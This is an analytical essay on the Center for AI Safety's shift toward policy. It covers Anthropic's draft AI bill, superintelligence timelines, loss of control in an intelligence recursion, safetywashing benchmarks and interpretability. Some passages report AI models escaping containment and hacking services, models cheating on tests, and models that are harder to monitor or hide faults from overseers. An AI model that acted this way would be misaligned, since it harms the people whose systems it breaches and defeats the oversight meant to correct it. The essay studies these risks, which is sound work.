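A month before the letter, Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

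California's SB 53 uses similar figures to help define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for and report on, while the draft uses them to limit when officials can act. The word "imminent" could make that limit very strict. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing a million deaths has an expected death toll of 10,000, but a company's lawyers could argue in court that a 1 percent chance is not imminent.

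Under the draft bill, independent evaluators would assess the models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing. The companies could pay these evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). An evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

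Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the Frontier Act, the bipartisan House bill, and thought the draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that Anthropic, long associated with safety, was on the defensive.

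Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that policymakers had asked for the draft, which put proposals the company had promoted for months into legal language. He said it left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about slowing development were too new. Mowshowitz answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that lawmakers treat a company's draft as its opening request, so they learn from an incomplete one what the company would settle for. Anthropic soon said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

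In June, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*). The October draft met that condition only if a law with such a high threshold for intervention counts as rigorous, and many people who had supported Anthropic's position in June evidently thought it did not.

The rest of the lobbying record is less one-sided. In 2024 Anthropic pressed for changes that weakened SB 1047, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 in 2025. 404 Media reported that in October of that year David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation. Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment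 to American AI leadership* (2025) that the company would speak honestly about risks and work with anyone serious about getting AI right.

Sacks thought Anthropic wanted too much regulation, while the center thought Anthropic's draft would achieve too little. Both could be right that the company preferred rules it found acceptable. But the leaked draft supports the charge that Anthropic was ready to accept a weak law in 2026, which is narrower than the charge in the letter. Amodei outlined a considerably stricter law in November, but only after the backlash.

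#### Whether Anthropic is a safe company

The center's own test results complicate its conclusion if "safe" means safer than competitors, because it had been publishing evidence in Anthropic's favor for a year. Its Risk Index ranked Claude Opus 4.5 as the safest model in late 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average cheating rate on CheatBench.

The letter presumably applied an absolute standard, since a laboratory could behave better than all its rivals and still take a risk with everyone's lives that nobody had agreed to. Neither test measures that risk. The 2026 break-ins by Anthropic's models are also hard to reconcile with any strict meaning of the word. But the other frontier developers, including xAI, would also fail an absolute standard, and the center had singled out the developer whose models did best on its tests.

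## How soon the center expects superintelligence

A company that risks everyone's lives is a more urgent problem if superintelligence is three years away than if it is thirty. Hendrycks has talked publicly about timing since at least 2023, but he tends to give rough ranges instead of specific years. The dates he and his colleagues mention also refer to different events.

### Human-level AI, automated research and superintelligence

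In March 2025, Hendrycks told Frazier that AGI often means a system that can do the intellectual work of a typical person, though the definition "keeps changing," and that superintelligence is a much higher standard. The 2025 strategy also describes an intelligence recursion, in which AI research becomes fully automated. This is a separate event and a likely route from AGI to superintelligence.

The three need not come in that order. Hendrycks expected AI abilities to stay uneven, and thought AIs might do most of the work on mathematics papers before a robot could fold his laundry. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists both a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and AI's continuing struggle to run a business among that year's evidence. An AI that still failed at many ordinary tasks might be good enough at AI research to start a recursion. A government therefore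 can't infer from an AGI forecast when to expect the recursion that the 2025 strategy tries to deter.

AI's effect on the economy also lags behind its capabilities. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027. He treats adoption separately, since regulation could slow it and AI could speed it up by managing its own installation. A reader of the blog combined the two estimates and got a one in 16 chance that AI would replace half of knowledge workers by 2030.

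People who compare forecasts often confuse these events. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025), a podcast debate between him, Hendrycks and the AI skeptic Gary Marcus, describes him as predicting AGI by 2028. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for another podcast, his median date for superintelligence moved from 2027 to 2029. The 2028 and 2029 dates may differ partly because the first is for AGI and the second is for superintelligence, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that he pushed his forecast back a year.

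### The record since 2022

When the center opened, most machine-learning researchers thought human-level AI was decades away. Their combined forecast in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave a 50 percent chance of it by 2059, only two years earlier than the 2016 forecast of 2061. *X-risk analysis for AI research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offered strategies for having a long-term impact on the safety of future systems, but its abstract gives no date for those systems.

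In September 2023, Hendrycks told TIME that he would have to work for another 20 years at most, because by then AI would have automated his job or everyone would be dead. That implies an outer limit of 2043, well before the date in the survey. Because he gave only a limit, he may have expected AI to be able to do his job in five years or in 18.

About a year later he was still unsure how far existing methods would go. In The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, an undated podcast episode that appears to be from autumn 2024, he expected larger models trained on more data to be substantially smarter. He gave little weight to new designs, which he thought had helped much less than computing power and data since the transformer. But developers were already training on most of the public text on the internet, and he thought that "maybe the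 scaling will stop sometime soon," depending on whether AI-written text could make up the shortage.

By March 2025 Hendrycks sounded more certain that time was short. He told Frazier that AGI could come "even in the next few years" and described an intelligence recursion that might produce superintelligence about a year after it began. The main change was the arrival of reasoning models. The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy*, published the same month, mentions only "the years ahead." In the introduction, Hendrycks and colleagues compare the state of AI to that of nuclear physics in 1933, when Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction, to show how experts can dismiss a danger. The first atomic bomb came 12 years later, but they do not present that interval as a forecast for AI.

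In June 2025, the notes to the Machine Learning Street Talk debate summarized Hendrycks's view as being that there were years, not decades, to prevent catastrophe. Khoja, who had helped him defend the strategy that September, gave the center's most precise forecast in October in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott 2025). He put the chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent on the center's AGI definition at 50 percent by the end of 2028 and 80 percent by the end of 2030. These estimates imply a 60 percent chance of such a release in 2029 or 2030 if none had happened by then.

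Khoja reached these figures by asking what kind of advance each missing ability would need. He and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering would fix most of the gaps, including weak visual reasoning and false statements. Only long-term memory seemed to need a breakthrough, about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. The method is sensible but probably makes the remaining work look more predictable than it is. The best models did little better than guessing on one test of intuitive physics, and Khoja and Hiscott expected normal progress to fix this mainly because general improvements tend to raise many scores at once.

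Hendrycks contributed substantially to the article, but the forecast is Khoja's. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in it, and he left the dates unchanged.

The record suggests that Hendrycks's timelines shortened between late 2024 and early 2025. By then the center had been advising governments for more than a year, its lobbying arm had fought for SB 1047, and Hendrycks had been predicting a military arms race since 2023, so shorter timelines don't explain why the center began working with governments. They much better explain why the strategy paper came out when it did, and Hendrycks gave the speed of reasoning models as one of his reasons. The evidence for a change is still thin, because it comes mostly from remarks in interviews and his 2023 limit never excluded an early date.

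Although he now expected AI sooner, he had not become more pessimistic about the result. In the March 2025 interview he put the chance of a catastrophe at about 50-50, down from 80 percent "some years ago," and said there was now more of a strategy. The 80 percent he had given TIME was the chance of catastrophe if an international arms race took place, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing. Both figures could be true if, for example, the chance of a race were 62.5 percent and there were no risk without one.

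### How much time the strategy needs

Some parts of the strategy could start almost at once. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology, and Hendrycks said the government could use existing law to make AI companies report what their models can do. He imagined officials in the White House Situation Room learning of a big Chinese project without knowing how far American companies had got. He estimated that testing a model for dangerous uses takes about a week.

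Chip controls are much slower. Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act 19 months after its introduction. If it became law at the end of 2026 with the one-year deadline in the House committee's version, exporters would have until about the end of 2027 to comply. Untracked chips already smuggled by then would remain in use for years afterward.

Agreements between rivals take longer still. The United States and the Soviet Union began formal talks on limiting strategic arms in November 1969 and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty two and a half years later, in May 1972. At that pace, American and Chinese negotiators who started in December 2026 would finish in the middle of 2029, after Khoja's median date for AGI. The Open Skies Treaty took 37 years, from President Eisenhower's proposal in 1955 to its signing in 1992.

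The September 2025 defense of the strategy assumes that governments will have time to notice, warn and negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months to years and want the standoff to hold "for some years." They also quote Sam Altman on the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. The tenfold speed-up in the 2025 paper, a decade's research in a year, might leave rivals time to respond, but doing it in a month would be a 120-fold speed-up and would probably leave governments too little time.

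Very long timelines would cause different problems. Hendrycks told Frazier that making AI companies secure against a superpower would take many years and make them much less competitive. That supports the strategy only if superintelligence arrives before they could finish. With 20 years to prepare, a determined state could bury its datacenters, vet its researchers and close its networks, after which its rivals could no longer sabotage its work. Chip controls would also weaken, because better training methods would keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous training run needs.

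Field-building benefits most from a long wait for superintelligence. In the center's own example, new safety researchers take 13 years to become professors. Almost three such generations fit between 2022 and the survey's date of 2059, but less than half of one fits between 2022 and Khoja's median.

| Time until a recursion can start | Threat of sabotage | Chip controls | Field-building |
|---|---|---|---|
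| 1 year | relies on the spying and cyber tools that states already have | tracking has barely begun | depends on people already trained |
| 5 years | time for red lines and perhaps inspections | tracking covers many new chips | new doctoral students finish |
| 20 years | rivals may have hardened their projects | a dangerous run needs very few chips | students of today's students become professors |

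The full strategy therefore fits a middle range of timelines, in which superintelligence is roughly three to ten years away. These limits are a judgment, and a crisis could shorten negotiations considerably. But Hendrycks's 2025 statements fall within the range, as does most of Khoja's forecast at the time the paper came out.

That doesn't prove the center chose the strategy because of its timelines. Somebody who had no idea when superintelligence would arrive might also spread effort across several plans, as the center did by keeping its technical programs. Forecasters also usually assume that nobody will intervene. AI Impacts, for example, asked the researchers it surveyed to suppose that science continued without major disruption. The strategy is an attempt to cause a disruption, so an early forecast is partly a reason to hurry, not just a reason to expect failure.

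### Forecasts from the other camps

Aschenbrenner's argument for racing depended on an early and fairly exact schedule. In "Situational Awareness" he expected something close to an automated AI researcher in 2026 or 2027, a tenfold acceleration of research by 2028, and superintelligence by the end of the decade. Hendrycks gave a similar timeline nine months later. According to Khoja and Hiscott, Amodei had predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026. Both sides of the 2025 dispute between racing and deterrence thought superintelligence might be close, so they disagreed mostly about how rivals would react.

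Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a date. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website for their book, they write that such AI may take another ten years or a breakthrough may come tomorrow. They note that superforecasters, people with an excellent record in prediction contests, had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad by 2025. AI did so that July. This bad miss supports the advice not to rely on a schedule, though it doesn't make every forecast worthless. A halt also depends much less on timing than deterrence does, because it only has to begin early enough.

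The philosopher Toby Ord supports a similar policy, though his timelines are much longer. He told Wiblin in 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that AIs improving themselves probably would not cause an intelligence explosion. He still considered an explosion credible enough that he supported a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable deal between the United States and China. He also wanted a mix of work that would be useful whether AGI came the next year or after 2040, which resembles the center's early argument for diversifying.

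Ord expects superintelligence to take a long time and wants a moratorium, while Aschenbrenner expected it soon and wanted a race, so a person's forecast alone is little help in predicting which policy they will choose. It is more useful for judging whether a policy can be ready in time.

### How close automated research was in late 2026

Several forecasters pushed their dates back in 2025. Kokotajlo's median moved to 2029, partly because a study by METR, a group that measures what AI can do, suggested that coding assistants might be slowing experienced programmers down. He gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that progress would stall for a long time. Opinion then shifted back toward shorter timelines. Wiblin had set out in 2026 to explain why timelines were getting longer, and later called the result possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

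Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* in May that he did not expect AI research to run without people that year, but thought a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two. He was most confident about a demonstration with a model below the frontier. Anthropic benefits when people think its technology is powerful, though Clark said he reached his conclusion reluctantly and doubted that society was ready. If he is right, full automation could arrive before Khoja's median date for AGI.

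By September Amodei was reporting that AI was speeding up the development of its successors. That is evidence of AI-assisted research but not of a recursion. In November Epoch AI found that no model met its standard for employees, which also suggests that some of the hardest parts remained. Neither is good evidence about how long the last step will take, because a company could automate most of its research gradually and then need only a small improvement to do without people.

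Governments might be slow to recognize how soon superintelligence could arrive. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?* (2026), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology discussed automated AI research as a major source of strategic surprise. Hendrycks had expected officials to join what Schmidt calls the "San Francisco school," which holds that AI could become extremely powerful this decade. But the median American security professional surveyed in 2026 expected AGI by 2032, four years after Khoja's median. Officials who share that view may overestimate how long they have to prepare.

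On Clark's schedule, a recursion might be possible by the middle of 2028, about 18 months after Hendrycks called for a pause. That is enough time to write red lines and begin tracking new chips, but probably too little to negotiate a treaty at the pace of the 1970s. That summer, Choussat had proposed a faster option in the center's magazine, AI Frontiers. American and Chinese auditors would get comprehensive access to the major AI companies, though the two governments would still have to agree to let them in.

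## What the turn says about the technical problem

Audits and treaties would matter less if engineers could reliably control advanced AI. The center began by recruiting researchers to find a way to do this, so its growing interest in chips, deterrence and pauses could suggest that it no longer expects them to succeed. Hendrycks has often written about the technical problem, and those writings are more direct evidence of his views than the center's conduct.

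His bluntest statement is in the 2025 strategy, where Hendrycks and colleagues write that managing AI risk "is not primarily a technical challenge." They divide the work into tame and wicked problems. A tame problem has clear boundaries and a test for success, so researchers can experiment until they find an answer. A wicked problem is open-ended, its requirements are ambiguous, and each attempted solution can create new difficulties. It needs continual management because it has no final solution. Most topics in the strategy contain both kinds:

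| Topic | Tame part | Wicked part |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | train models to refuse harmful requests | coordinate countries and give companies reasons to prevent misuse |
| Compute security | add location checks to chips | enforce export controls |
| Information security | patch known flaws in developers' computers | guard against insiders without crippling the work |
| Loss of control | make current AIs follow instructions | steer a population of rapidly changing AIs, upgrade safeguards along with them, and search for unknown failures |

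In the first three rows, the wicked part is mostly getting people and governments to act, which supports the claim that the challenge is not primarily technical. The last row supports it less well, because upgrading safeguards and searching models for hidden failures are jobs for machine-learning researchers, even if that work never ends. Computer security has no final solution either, but companies still need engineers to work on it. That loss of control is a wicked problem is therefore weak evidence about how much technical research could help.

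### Why losing control would be the default

Hendrycks and colleagues are fairly hopeful about controlling a single AI system, and they describe two methods. Output control rewards a model for good behavior and penalizes bad behavior, but this might only teach it to hide its real values, much as a psychopath might learn to lie better to a parole board. Representation control changes the activity inside the model. They think the two together give reasonable but imperfect control over current systems, as long as developers apply them carefully throughout development.

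They also think models need this correction. They write that models by default acquire values nobody programmed, and that GPT-4o, left uncorrected, preferred the existence of an OpenAI model to the life of a middle-class American. They suggest training models on the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people who deliberate and vote.

They are much more pessimistic about an intelligence recursion, in which AIs design their successors without human researchers. They consider losing control of a "full-throttle" recursion "highly likely and the default," even with the best existing safeguards. Controlling a recursion requires controlling its first generation of AIs, and current safeguards are only moderately reliable. Engineers usually improve unreliable technology by testing it repeatedly, but testing a recursion's later stages at full scale would risk the disaster the tests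 were meant to prevent. People might also get only one chance, because they could not return to a safer version after losing control.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the reliability of each step. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, the 2022 paper by Hendrycks and Mazeika, measures reliability in "nines." If a system works with probability *p*, its number of nines is:

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

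A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.9 percent of the time has three. Suppose a recursion runs through ten generations of AI, and people have the same independent chance *p* of keeping control of each. They keep control throughout with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Nines per generation | Chance of keeping control of one generation | Chance of keeping control of all ten |
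|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% |
| 2 | 99% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% |

Loss of control is likely with one nine. Three nines reduce the risk to 1 percent, which is still more than 3,000 times the limit Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test. Meeting his limit would take about six and a half nines in every generation.

The real chance would also change over time, rising if the AIs helped to invent better safeguards and falling if their successors became better at hiding what they were doing. Nobody has measured either effect in a real recursion, so the claim about the default is an informed judgment.

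The prediction is also partly a judgment about how developers would behave. Hendrycks and colleagues call a recursion "currently ill-advised" but list measures for a project that went ahead anyway. Developers could limit the AIs' hacking skills, cut the datacenter off from outside networks, and tell the AIs little about their situation. Lie detectors could look for signs of deception, and AIs could check one another's code. Human reviewers would be the last safeguard, but they would slow the work to human speed. All of these measures take time or computing power, so a developer in a race would be tempted to skip them. The prediction applies to a recursion at full speed, so the same strategy can allow a slow, supervised one later.

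### How much of this dates from 2022

Hendrycks held most of these views when the center opened. In their 2022 paper, he and Mazeika called safety "an emergent property" of a system that includes people and institutions as well as machines. They drew on the study of accidents in hazardous industries, where investigators have largely stopped looking for a single root cause. Many of the factors they listed are organizational, such as safety culture, competitive pressure, regulation, and the budget of the safety team.

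They summarized the danger from any hazard in an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. A chemical company can reduce hazard by using safer chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. The ability to cope is how well people can recover after an accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that it "may be zero" once humans lose control of a strong AI system, which would make the risk limitless. The warning about a single chance was therefore three years old when it appeared in the national-security strategy.

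They also ruled out perfect safety, because adversaries and unforeseen events make it impossible to remove every risk. The idea of a wicked problem also appears in Hendrycks's textbook. The *Conclusion* of its chapter on complex systems (AI Safety Book) rejects the view that AI safety is a mathematical puzzle that can be solved once and for all. The book's description calls safety a societal challenge and "not just a problem for researchers in machine learning," which is how Hendrycks had come to present the subject to students.

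The emphasis did change. The 2022 paper treats existential risk from AI mainly as a tail risk, improbable but severe enough to deserve preparation, and notes that some estimates of its probability over the next century were in the single digits. The 2025 strategy describes loss of control as the expected result of a recursion, which leading companies were planning to carry out. The two statements are compatible because the later one applies only if a recursion happens, but the danger becomes much more urgent when a recursion looks likely.

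A reader of *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, an essay in Hendrycks and Woodside's 2022 series, objected early on that an iterative process might not help if the first misaligned AI would kill everyone. This exposed a gap in the 2022 approach. Continual management depends on people surviving their mistakes and learning from them, which a fast recursion might not allow.

The 2025 strategy answers this objection by trying to prevent a fast recursion. Engineers cannot do that on their own, because any company or country with enough chips could start one. Someone who believed that control needs constant adjustment, and that a fast recursion leaves no time for it, would have good reason to turn to governments, even if they expected technical research to keep improving.

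### Which safety research measures safety

Hendrycks and Mazeika had defined tractability partly by whether researchers could measure a problem and were making progress on it. Two years later, the center's *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the field's benchmarks measured safety at all by comparing dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability.

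For its main analysis of language models, "Safetywashing" tested 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. It put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capabilities score. The paper then compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark, using a rank correlation in which 100 percent means an identical order and −100 percent means the reverse.

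For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues considered anything below 40 percent low. In this selection of their results, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model:

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
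| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Material for studying human oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench tasks | −31.4% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of hazardous biological knowledge | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks largely tracked general ability. A company could train a bigger model, score higher on TruthfulQA and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Their criticism also covered ETHICS, a benchmark that the center's director had helped create before the center existed.

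Two measures of calibration show how the confusion can arise. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. Let *c* be the confidence a model states and *a* its actual accuracy at that level of confidence. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the average of:

(*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The first term of the Brier score measures calibration. The second shrinks as a model becomes highly accurate, however well calibrated it is. A model that is right 95 percent of the time but always assigns its answers 85 percent confidence scores about 0.06. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 70 percent of the time scores a much worse 0.21. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure based on the first term alone.

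The case against other benchmarks is weaker. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions made difficult so that researchers could study how people might supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Better models answer more of the questions correctly, but that is little evidence that a method of supervision works. Researchers can test that by keeping the model the same and changing the method. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to follow such rules less strictly once a benchmark becomes popular. This is a fair warning about publicity, but it does not show that the research is worthless.

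The sample of 26 models was also fairly small, so a measured correlation of 40 percent could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0 to 70 percent. The extreme results are much more reliable than the borderline ones.

Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment theory, by which they mean reasoning down from large dangers to research topics, is "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research." They accept that speculation can help identify dangers, but object to using long chains of verbal argument to predict how neural networks will behave. They advise researchers to leave problems that larger models will probably solve and to work on those that persist or get worse. In their data, flattery and hazardous knowledge both got worse as models grew. This advice assumes that some technical problems can be solved, so their criticism of alignment theory does not mean they have given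 up on alignment.

The study also helped the center's later policy work by reporting the correlation between computing power and performance that the 2025 strategy used to argue for controlling chips. If most of the difference between models comes from computing power, a government that controls chips has considerable influence over AI, whatever safety researchers discover.

### The argument over interpretability

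Two months after the strategy came out, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) attacked one of the most prominent programs in alignment research. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a model by finding the neurons and circuits responsible for each task. Amodei had called for more of this work in April 2025, hoping for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Among other benefits, he thought it could help people judge whether AI systems were sentient and make AI usable where the law requires an explanation for a decision.

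Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that such explanations exist in a form people could use. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can take in about a paragraph, or a kilobyte. An explanation of that length would have to compress the model about a billionfold and would lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare the approach to forecasting the weather by following every molecule in the atmosphere.

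They also point to the field's record:

- Researchers used saliency maps to highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when somebody replaced layers of the model with random numbers.
- In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated one neuron of the language model BERT. The pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences.
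- A DeepMind team spent months on a single task in its Chinchilla model. The components it found worked less well after a slight change in the task's format.
- Sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's activity down into a small number of features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. DeepMind researchers then gave them lower priority.

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and recommend planning on the assumption that the approach will fail.

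The record justified caution in May 2025, but the compression argument relies on too high a standard for an explanation. A safety team may only need to know whether a model is lying or planning to escape, which it can learn without a complete account of the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott nearly accept this when they note that a real MRI scan is useful even though it cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron.

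They also suggest that interpretability owed much of its attention to Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers, but that explanation is incomplete. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) was written by researchers from Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and Northeastern University as well as Anthropic. Broad interest doesn't prove that a method works, but it makes Anthropic's influence a less convincing explanation for the attention.

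Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons. Researchers might compare a model's internal activity when it answers honestly with its activity when it answers dishonestly, then strengthen the pattern associated with honesty. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using the approach to remove dangerous knowledge from models, make them more resistant to attacks and more honest, and change their values. One reader replied that the two approaches overlap. In their study of a small language model, 13 of 15 features had almost no effect individually, but some groups of features that were active together had several times the effect of the strongest single feature.

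The center continued to work on such methods alongside its policy work. It has helped develop safeguards meant to remain in place even if someone downloads a model and tries to train them away, and it built MASK and CheatBench to measure dishonesty. Representation methods only partly reduced lying on MASK.

Even so, Hendrycks and Hiscott write that safety research can make significant progress without a mechanistic understanding of AI, and call this a "cause for optimism." It would be odd for Hendrycks, the center's director, to write this so soon after the strategy paper if he had concluded that technical work was hopeless.

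### From conduct to belief

The center's conduct alone is consistent with at least three explanations for its turn. The center might have decided that technical safety work was hopeless. It might have thought that the work helped but could not succeed unless states slowed the race. Or it might have thought that, however well the research was going, a few people with technical knowledge could have more influence in policy than in a growing research field.

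Bayes' rule shows how much the turn should change an observer's mind. The observer starts with a probability for each explanation, multiplies it by the chance that the center would have turned toward governments if that explanation were true, and rescales the results so they total 100 percent. The second half of the table repeats the process for the center's decision to continue its technical research. All the starting numbers are invented for illustration.

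| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of a turn | Probability after the turn | Chance of continuing research | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work is hopeless | 30% | 80% | 36% | 30% | 17% |
| It helps but needs state action | 40% | 70% | 42% | 90% | 59% |
| Policy was the better opening | 30% | 50% | 22% | 70% | 24% |

By itself, the turn raises the probability of hopelessness only from 30 to 36 percent, because all three explanations make a turn fairly likely. The continued research is more informative, because an organization that had given up would have less reason to keep funding it. But organizations sometimes continue programs out of habit or because funders like them. If a center without hope had a 60 percent chance of continuing the research anyway, the final probability of hopelessness would be 29 percent, close to the initial 30 percent.

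Hendrycks's stated reasons support the other two explanations. In Time's 2023 profile *Dan Hendrycks*, he hoped governments or international institutions would deal with the competitive pressures that worried him most. Better algorithms would not remove those pressures. The 2022 paper also advised researchers to prepare for crises, quoting the economist Milton Friedman's view that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas already available. Writing a strategy before Washington was paying close attention fits that advice well.

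Statements like these need some discounting, because a nonprofit has reason to sound hopeful about research when it recruits researchers and to stress the limits of research when it wants governments to act. But Hendrycks was making both points at about the same time. They are consistent because he was fairly optimistic about controlling individual systems and pessimistic about controlling a recursion.

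His call for a pause in November 2026 does not entirely fit that account. The 2025 strategy allowed ordinary training runs, which made sense if developers could control the resulting models reasonably well. His call to stop those runs suggests either that he had become less confident in that control or that he thought new models would lead almost directly to a recursion. His stated reason was political, and Constantin reported that he wanted companies to close jailbreaks and backdoors during the pause. He still seemed to think engineers could make existing models safer if they had time.

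### The case for more alignment research

Critics can accept all of this and still think the center undervalues alignment research. In the ten-generation example, raising reliability from 90 to 99 percent per generation turns a probable loss of control into a 90 percent chance of keeping it. Few policies could reduce the danger as much. Political measures also eventually depend on technical progress. MIRI's proposed halt, for instance, would last until alignment researchers had established a record of success, so neglecting the research could make the halt permanent or tempt governments to end it too early.

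Amodei argued for slowing down partly because researchers could do a lot with the extra time, and the center's own data give this some support. Cheating rates on CheatBench vary widely between advanced models, which suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal. GPT-6.2 Astra's very low rate in Gray Swan's later test suggests that at least one kind of misbehavior can become rare.

Events that year supported the center's pessimism. The escaped OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Containment is one of the layers that Hendrycks and colleagues recommended for a recursion, and it failed well before anyone had announced one. OpenAI responded with new protocols and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs on hold while smaller ones continued. The company could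 evidently improve its safeguards, but it did so after the models had escaped, which might be too late in a recursion.

A low rate of observed misbehavior is also less reassuring if misbehavior is becoming harder to detect. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, reported concerns that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor for misaligned behavior. A measured violation rate of 0.9 percent means a true rate of 1 percent if the monitor catches nine in ten violations, but 9 percent if it catches one in ten. Researchers therefore have to show that their monitors still catch violations as reliably as before if they want to treat better scores as evidence of better alignment.

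The companies' conduct suggests that they consider safety work useful but too slow. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause fits both Amodei's view that researchers can use extra time well and the center's view that safeguards have been falling behind. But a pause on release does not by itself stop a company from using a new model internally, where a recursion would begin.

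The critics have the better argument about the value of research, since the center's claim that the challenge is not primarily technical understates the technical part relative to its own analysis. The center is more convincing about the order of events. Success with today's models would not show that the same methods could control many generations of AIs designed by other AIs. A company would be gambling if it started that recursion before anyone knew whether the methods would work.

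Researchers could learn something about this without a full-scale test. Jack Clark expected the first demonstration of a model training its own successor to involve a system below the frontier. With such a system, researchers could plant known faults in one generation and check whether their safeguards caught them in the next. Safeguards that kept working over several generations would weaken the claim that loss of control is the default, although small models may be less able to hide their faults than large ones. If the safeguards failed even on these weaker systems, adding more capable AIs would be very hard to defend.
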